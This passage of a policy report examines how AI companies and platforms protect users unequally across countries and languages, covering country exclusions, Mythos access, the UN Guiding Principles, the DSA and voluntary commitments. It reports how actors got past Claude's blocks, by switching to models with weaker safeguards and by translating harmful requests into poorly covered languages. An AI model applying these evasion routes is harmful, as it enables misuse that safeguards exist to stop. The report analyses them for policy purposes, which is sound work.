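AI companies also exclude whole countries. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and OpenAI does not allow access from China. Like Grok's limits on images, these rules depend on where a user appears to be, and the operators from China and Iran in the table disguised their location. The Iranian propagandists also registered with foreign phone numbers, whose price the Cambridge index tracks. When Anthropic sees signs that someone is using an account from an excluded country, it can require proof of identity, and it bans users who do not provide it.

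The exclusions affect many people who mean no harm. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. People in excluded countries often turn to resellers for Claude, where they have less protection than other users. One group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers sold cheap "Claude" access that led to a different model, and stole its customers' login details. Other resellers recorded customers' conversations and sold them to AI developers as training data.

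Resale also makes enforcement less precise. One banned account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so Anthropic could not treat a dangerous customer differently from a harmless one. Bans did not always last. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down a platform that gave life-science researchers in excluded countries covert access to Claude, but its operator returned within days.

That platform provides some of the best evidence that misuse moves when a company blocks it. Its developers had it use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not claim that the researchers intended harm, but it considered some of their work on viruses dangerous. Similarly, the Chinese AI developer Zhipu tried to collect answers about hacking from Anthropic's Fable model to train its own, and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude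 model and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

In both cases Anthropic could see the block, the switch to another model and the reason for the switch, which researchers comparing countries almost never can. Anthropic also has an interest in this account, because Zhipu is a competitor and tougher action against such copying would help Anthropic. The cases concern movement between AI models and do not show that users in any particular country suffered as a result.

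Using several models does not by itself show displacement. The Kenyan operator whom OpenAI reported to Anthropic had already returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban. The ban may have pushed the operator to Claude, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages of the same operation, so the operator could have been using both from the start.

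Misuse is hardest to study when it moves to open-weight models, because nobody monitors a model that runs on the user's own computer. OpenAI had found that China's covert online operations emphasise Chinese open-weight models run locally. Yet the two Chinese campaigns it reported in June 2026 used ChatGPT to attack American AI policy, and it could not determine why they chose ChatGPT. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote more convincing English. If such operators moved to local models, OpenAI would ban fewer of them, and its figures would look the same as if they had stopped. Any failures by those models to refuse harmful requests, which are often more common in languages with little training data, would then matter more.

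### Which countries got early access to Mythos

Countries also differ in their access to AI for cyber defence. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Business Today (2026) described these first partners as US-based.

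On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name them. A person familiar with the matter named most of the countries to the Financial Times for *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*, and Business Today repeated the list.

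| Region | Countries named as having access by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| North America | US, Canada |
| Europe | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Asia | India, Japan, South Korea |
| Oceania | Australia, New Zealand |
| Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia | None |

NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. The list is incomplete, since it names only 14 countries besides the US. But India is the only one that is not rich, which is fairly strong evidence of unequal access.

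Countries without access can still gain some protection, because Anthropic chose organisations whose software many other countries use. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. The partners include Swift, whose messaging network serves banks almost everywhere, and Samsung, a new partner. If Samsung fixes a flaw in its phones, a user in Ghana would also be protected, provided the phone still gets updates, which would be a diffusion of benefits.

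It does much less for software that only one country uses. Anthropic reported that Russian-linked hackers broke into a North African government's technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records. Foreign partners were unlikely to check that authority's own systems. Mythos might not have prevented this breach, since the hackers got in with stolen login details, but the authority probably had few other tools of similar quality.

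The programme could even increase the risk for places that update slowly, such as a hospital with no security staff, because publishing a fix also tells attackers that the flaw exists. Some attackers in Anthropic's report specialised in exploiting systems whose owners had not yet installed a fix. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic wrote that verifying and fixing them had become the bottleneck.

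Access also depended on the US government, which barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and the related Fable 5 in mid-June 2026, citing security concerns. Anthropic suspended both models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide about two weeks later, but the announcements collected on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page show that Mythos 5 returned at first only for "a set of US organizations". Even allied countries that had relied on Mythos 5 for defence lost access for a time.

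Access has widened since then. In August, Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5 available through its security product and set up a $35 million fund for open-source software, which people use in every country (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Security teams can now apply to use the newest version, Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need tools this powerful, when roughly 200 had them. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, which could mean as early as December 2026, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

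## Rules and proposals for equal protection across countries

A company that operates worldwide needs more reviewers for India than for Malta, but people disagree about what it owes each country. Suppose a platform has 100 reviewers and serves three countries. A is large and rich, B has half as many users as A and less money, and C is small, poor and close to civil war.

| Way of dividing 100 reviewers | A (60 million users) | B (30 million) | C (10 million) |
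|---|---|---|---|
| By revenue | 80 | 17 | 3 |
| By users | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| By expected harm | 30 | 30 | 40 |

Companies rarely publicly defend dividing reviewers by revenue. One argument for it is that a market's revenue pays for its reviewers, and a company that has to spend more in C than it earns there may leave. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) suggests that market size may partly determine where platforms put their reviewers, even within the EU. The drawback is that three reviewers each working 40 hours a week can cover only 120 of the week's 168 hours, so nobody would be watching C for the other 48.

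Allocating reviewers in proportion to users treats every person alike. Critics used this standard when they compared the US's 87 percent share of Facebook's misinformation hours with its much smaller share of users. Allocating reviewers by expected harm gives C four reviewers per million users and A only half a reviewer. Meta's human rights staff defended their ranking of countries on the basis of expected harm, which has the most support in international standards.

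Expected harm is the hardest of the three to measure, though, because a platform with few reviewers in C detects little of the harm there. The estimate should also count only harm that reviewers can prevent. If militias in C organise by radio, 40 reviewers there might prevent less harm than 40 reviewers working on fraud in A.

### The UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations made the case for ranking by harm in its *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). Under Principle 11, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, beyond complying with national law and whether or not the local government meets its own obligations. The lack of a local legal requirement is therefore not a sufficient reason to withhold a protection, though X in effect relied on that reason when it limited some of Grok's images only where they were illegal.

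The principles measure severity by a harm's scale (how grave it is), scope (how many people it affects) and "irremediable character" (whether anyone can put it right). Under Principle 24, a company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe and those that would become irremediable if it delayed. Suppose that scams in A cost 10,000 people $200 each, while posts in C threaten the lives of 50 people. The scams affect more people, but the company could refund the victims, so it should deal with the posts in C first.

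This ranking only sets the order in which companies address harms. They should still address all the harms they are involved in, so a permanent bottom tier of countries would be hard to justify. But companies judge severity relative to the other harms they have identified, which favours the places where they have already looked. Under Principle 18, companies should consult the people affected in a way that allows for language barriers, which partly corrects for this.

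Under Principle 19, companies should budget enough to respond effectively to the harms they find. Under Principle 21, companies whose work risks severe harm should formally report how they address those risks, in enough detail for outsiders to judge the response. Facebook's 2019 tiers, however, became public only through a leak. Under the commentary on Principle 16, a company's lobbying should also be consistent with its human rights policy. Meta's playbook for delaying advertiser checks is hard to reconcile with this.

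The principles distinguish harm that a company contributes to from harm that is only linked to its services through somebody else. A company should stop its own contribution, but for linked harm it need only use whatever influence it has. Meta's own software moved the budgets of ads blocked in Taiwan to other countries, which looks more like a contribution than a link, though Meta could argue that the scammers cause the harm.

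No court enforces the principles, and they set no minimum number of reviewers for any country. The commentary on Principle 10 says that states should level the playing field "by raising the performance of laggards", but protection can also become more equal when the best-protected countries lose some of theirs. If Meta replaces fact-checking with Community Notes in Latin America, people there will have the same safeguard as Americans, but a weaker one than before.

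### How far the Digital Services Act reaches

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the most developed attempt to make protection more equal across a group of countries. It covers services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. Estonia alone could not credibly threaten Meta with the DSA's maximum fine, so its residents benefit from sharing a regulator with larger countries such as Germany.

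When a platform removes or restricts something, the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to give the user a statement of reasons and file a copy in a public database. Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million statements that eight platforms filed between September 2023 and January 2024. In 99.13 percent of cases the platform applied its decision across the EU or the European Economic Area, which also includes Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Most decisions enforce the platforms' own rules, which don't vary by country.

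This uniformity has a small gap, as about half of the statements listed every EEA country except Iceland. That may only reflect how a platform filled in the form. If not, people in Iceland, which has a population under 400,000, could still see posts that the platform had hidden in the rest of the EEA.

Platforms can also apply each decision everywhere while looking harder for violations in some places than in others. If a classifier catches a German scam and misses a Bulgarian one, the German post is removed in all 27 member states while the Bulgarian post stays up, and the database still shows a uniform decision. Platforms do not have to record the language of the post, and Papaevangelou and Votta found that none of the eight did. The database is therefore good evidence that a removal in one EU country usually protects the others, but it can't show whether speakers of different languages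 get equal protection.

The DSA's language requirements focus on the EU's official languages. Platforms must report how many of their moderators know Estonian, Latvian and Maltese, for example, but not how many know Arabic. *Making the Digital Service Act Work in Arabic* (Haj Taleb, 2026), a policy brief from an EU-funded project at the College of Europe, estimates that about five million EU residents speak Arabic. That is more than the combined populations of Estonia, Latvia and Malta.

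Haj Taleb proposes that the Commission designate additional languages once enough people in the EU use them on a service, starting with Arabic. Turkish, Ukrainian, Urdu, Chinese and Russian could follow. The largest platforms would then have to cover Arabic and its dialects in their risk assessments, report on their Arabic-speaking staff and their software's accuracy, and give Arabic speakers explanations and a complaints process they can understand. The Commission could start without new legislation, because the DSA already requires risk assessments to consider "specific regional or linguistic aspects".

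More enforcement in Arabic could also mean more mistakes. The Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence of war crimes, backed up nearly 1.2 million videos about Syria from 2012 to 2018 and estimated that Google had taken down about 123,000 (roughly 10 percent), including some that showed chemical attacks. Haj Taleb therefore ties the new duties to better explanations and appeals, not just more automated removals.

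People outside Europe could benefit too. Syrians and Moroccans were the two largest groups of new EU citizens in 2023, so platforms would need software that handles both Syrian and Moroccan Arabic, and the improved software would also work in Rabat. But the proposal does not require companies to use it there. A threshold based on use in the EU would probably do little for speakers of Kiswahili or Tamil.

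### What one country can do alone

Countries outside the EU can adopt its fines without gaining its bargaining power. Suppose a company earns $100 billion worldwide and $50 million in one small country. A fine at the DSA's maximum of 6 percent of worldwide turnover would be $6 billion, or 120 years of its revenue there, so the company would leave instead of paying. A company's earnings in a country roughly limit how much that country can threaten it with, whether through a fine or a block. Taiwan and Indonesia had enough bargaining power because both are valuable markets.

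Ten such countries acting together could put $500 million a year at risk. A joint rule would also stop an ad blocked in one of them from reappearing in another, which no member could do alone. But agreeing on a rule takes time, whereas Indonesia blocked Grok within days.

### What AI companies promised in New Delhi

Companies can also promise equal treatment without any law. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, a group of AI developers announced the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *India’s AI Trajectory* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian developers among the signatories. The list may be incomplete, but it does not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese company. Some of the widest gaps in refusals between languages were in open-weight models, many of which come from developers not on the list.

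One commitment concerns publishing data on how people use AI, and the other concerns languages. According to *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), companies agreed to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South. The Indian ministry's looser account, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), describes organisations and governments working together on datasets, benchmarks and expertise, with "flexibility" in the choice of tools and methods.

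Neither account mentions a deadline, a number of languages or a duty to publish results. Both focus on whether AI works well in a language, so a company could keep the promise by checking that its model answers questions correctly in Hindi, without checking whether it refuses harmful requests in Hindi.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, complained that the outcome left out many of the dangers discussed at the summit. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcomed the language commitment but feared that it would become a box-checking exercise. They want evaluators who are independent of the companies, regularly published results,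 and tests written for local conditions. For example, a health test translated from English might contain little about tuberculosis, which is common in India.

The clearest follow-up is a July 2026 issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several of the signatories. In it, the Forum cites the commitments and admits that safety training is rarely done in languages other than English. Most safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The Forum proposes full testing for a group of high-priority languages, basic testing for more, and a minimum level of safety for low-resource ones, with results reported separately for each language.

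The brief advises companies but does not report what they have done. Ten months after the summit, no signatory appears to have published refusal rates by language as a result of the commitment.

Governments have since obtained other voluntary promises. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge focused on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December, several developers agreed to ten principles for "responsible development" drawn up in the UK (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Independent audits could provide the outside check that Bhatia and colleagues want, but only if auditors also test models in languages other than English.

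### Disclosure by country and language

Publishing figures is a modest remedy, but other remedies depend on it. To show whether protection is equal, platforms would need to publish how many reviewers and how much software they use for each language, and AI companies would need to publish how often their models respond unsafely in each language. To show whether misuse moves, companies would also need to publish monthly counts of blocked ads, requests and accounts by country. Meta has shown that it can track a blocked ad's budget from one country to others.

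Companies can object to publishing detailed figures because a table of the countries with the weakest protection would help scammers choose where to advertise. Principle 21 allows for this concern, since a company's reports should not put the people affected at risk. Companies could publish the most sensitive figures after a delay, or give them only to regulators and approved researchers.

Someone also has to check the figures platforms report. X reported to the EU's database that it moderated everything by hand, while its own transparency reports mentioned automated tools. Platforms also do not have to file a statement of reasons when they remove something on the order of a court or public authority, so the database contains little evidence of whether a government is using the system against its critics.

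### The case against uniform enforcement

Different countries can reasonably want different rules. A single worldwide rule on khat videos, for example, would have overridden TikTok's rule for either Kenya or Tanzania. The same safeguard can also have different effects in different countries, which is why the Oversight Board advised Meta to keep Community Notes out of some of them. Its warning also covered countries about to hold elections, according to Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*. Meta had asked for the Board's advice partly because press freedom and digital literacy vary widely, according to Just Security.

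Equal protection therefore can't always mean identical tools. But companies can also use "local conditions" as an excuse for spending less. One safeguard is to require them to publish each exception, the reason for it, and what protects people there instead. Meta's misinformation policy works partly this way. According to its Community Notes page, the company still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, whatever happens to fact-checking.

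A more serious worry is that some governments would use stronger enforcement against their critics. They could use a fast channel for reporting scams to complain about journalists, and a register of advertisers to find out who paid for a protest ad. They could also threaten reviewers hired in their country. Haj Taleb wants the League of Arab States to help coordinate work on Arabic moderation so that no single state's preferences dominate. But the League is made up of governments, several of which share an interest in silencing opponents.

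Companies can reduce this risk, though not remove it, by having reviewers judge posts from their home country while working abroad. A Tanzanian reviewer in Nairobi, for example, would be out of easy reach of the Tanzanian police. Companies can also publish government requests by country. Weak enforcement also leaves critics exposed, because they are often the targets of the abuse that platforms miss.

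Fixed costs are the strongest practical objection. Covering one language around the clock with one reviewer at a time takes about five people, so covering the EU's 24 official languages takes about 120. That would have been 2 percent of TikTok's 5,827 EU moderators in 2023, but more than 80 percent of LinkedIn's 146. A start-up with a tenth of LinkedIn's users would still need 120 people. Papaevangelou and Votta warn that the DSA could favour large companies in this way and discourage smaller platforms from trying other kinds of moderation.

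The DSA reduces the problem by reserving its heaviest duties for the largest platforms, and Principle 14 lets the means vary with a company's size. Shared classifiers and test data would also help, since several companies could split the cost of one good tool for Khmer. However, if small platforms are exempt, scammers may move to them.

A company may also find it simplest to apply the strictest country's rule everywhere. That might be welcome for a rule against fraud, but not for a ban on insulting a king. Platforms already have a reason to remove too much, because they can be fined for leaving up something illegal but are seldom fined for removing something legal. Geoblocking protected the victims of Grok's images poorly, but it is useful when a law punishes dissent, because it is better for the company to obey that law in one country than in all of them.

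### When a single global default works better

How much a worldwide safeguard adds to national ones depends largely on how much of the blocked misuse moves to other countries. Suppose three countries each suffer 100 units of harm a month from scam ads. Identity checks block 30 percent of that harm, close to the largest effect Meta measured, and 80 percent of the blocked harm reappears in countries without checks. The 80 percent figure is hypothetical because Meta has not published the real share.

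| Countries with checks | Harm in A | Harm in B | Harm in C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| A | 70 | 112 | 112 | 294 |
| A and B | 70 | 70 | 148 | 288 |
| All three | 70 | 70 | 70 | 210 |

The first two countries to act reduce the total by only 12 between them, because most of the harm moves to C. When C joins, the total falls by another 78, because the ads can no longer move to an unprotected country on that platform. If nothing moved, each country's checks would remove 30, and acting one at a time would work just as well as acting together, as long as every country eventually acted.

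There are reasons to prefer one default besides misuse moving between countries. The offender and victim sometimes live in different countries, as with sexualised images of a politician. For some misuse, speakers of any language can also exploit weak safeguards in another. A person who wants help with a biological weapon can translate the request into the language with the weakest safeguards and translate the answer back. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends testing attempts to get around safeguards in more languages than ordinary use would justify.

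A global default also needs broad agreement that the conduct is wrong, and applying it by mistake should cause little harm. Fraud, child sexual abuse and non-consensual sexual images of real people meet the first condition almost everywhere, but political speech does not. Identity checks for advertisers are a harder case because nearly every country bans fraud, but some also jail people for what they advertise. A company could require checks worldwide and still let dissidents in those countries verify their identity through a trusted organisation abroad.

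No international body can impose such a default. At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, rejected centralised oversight of AI. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British think tank, told TIME that full global consensus on governing AI was "a far cry from reality". In practice, a default becomes global when a company chooses to adopt it, as Google did with advertiser verification, or when it is required in so many large markets that separate national versions are no longer worth maintaining.

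A narrower rule could deal with part of the problem sooner. When a country's identity check blocks an ad, the platform could pause the campaign in every country until the advertiser verifies, instead of shifting that spending to other countries. Scammers would learn to leave that country out of their campaigns, so people elsewhere would still see the scam ads they see now, but the platform would no longer also send them the ads blocked in that country. An honest business would lose only the time it takes to upload a document.
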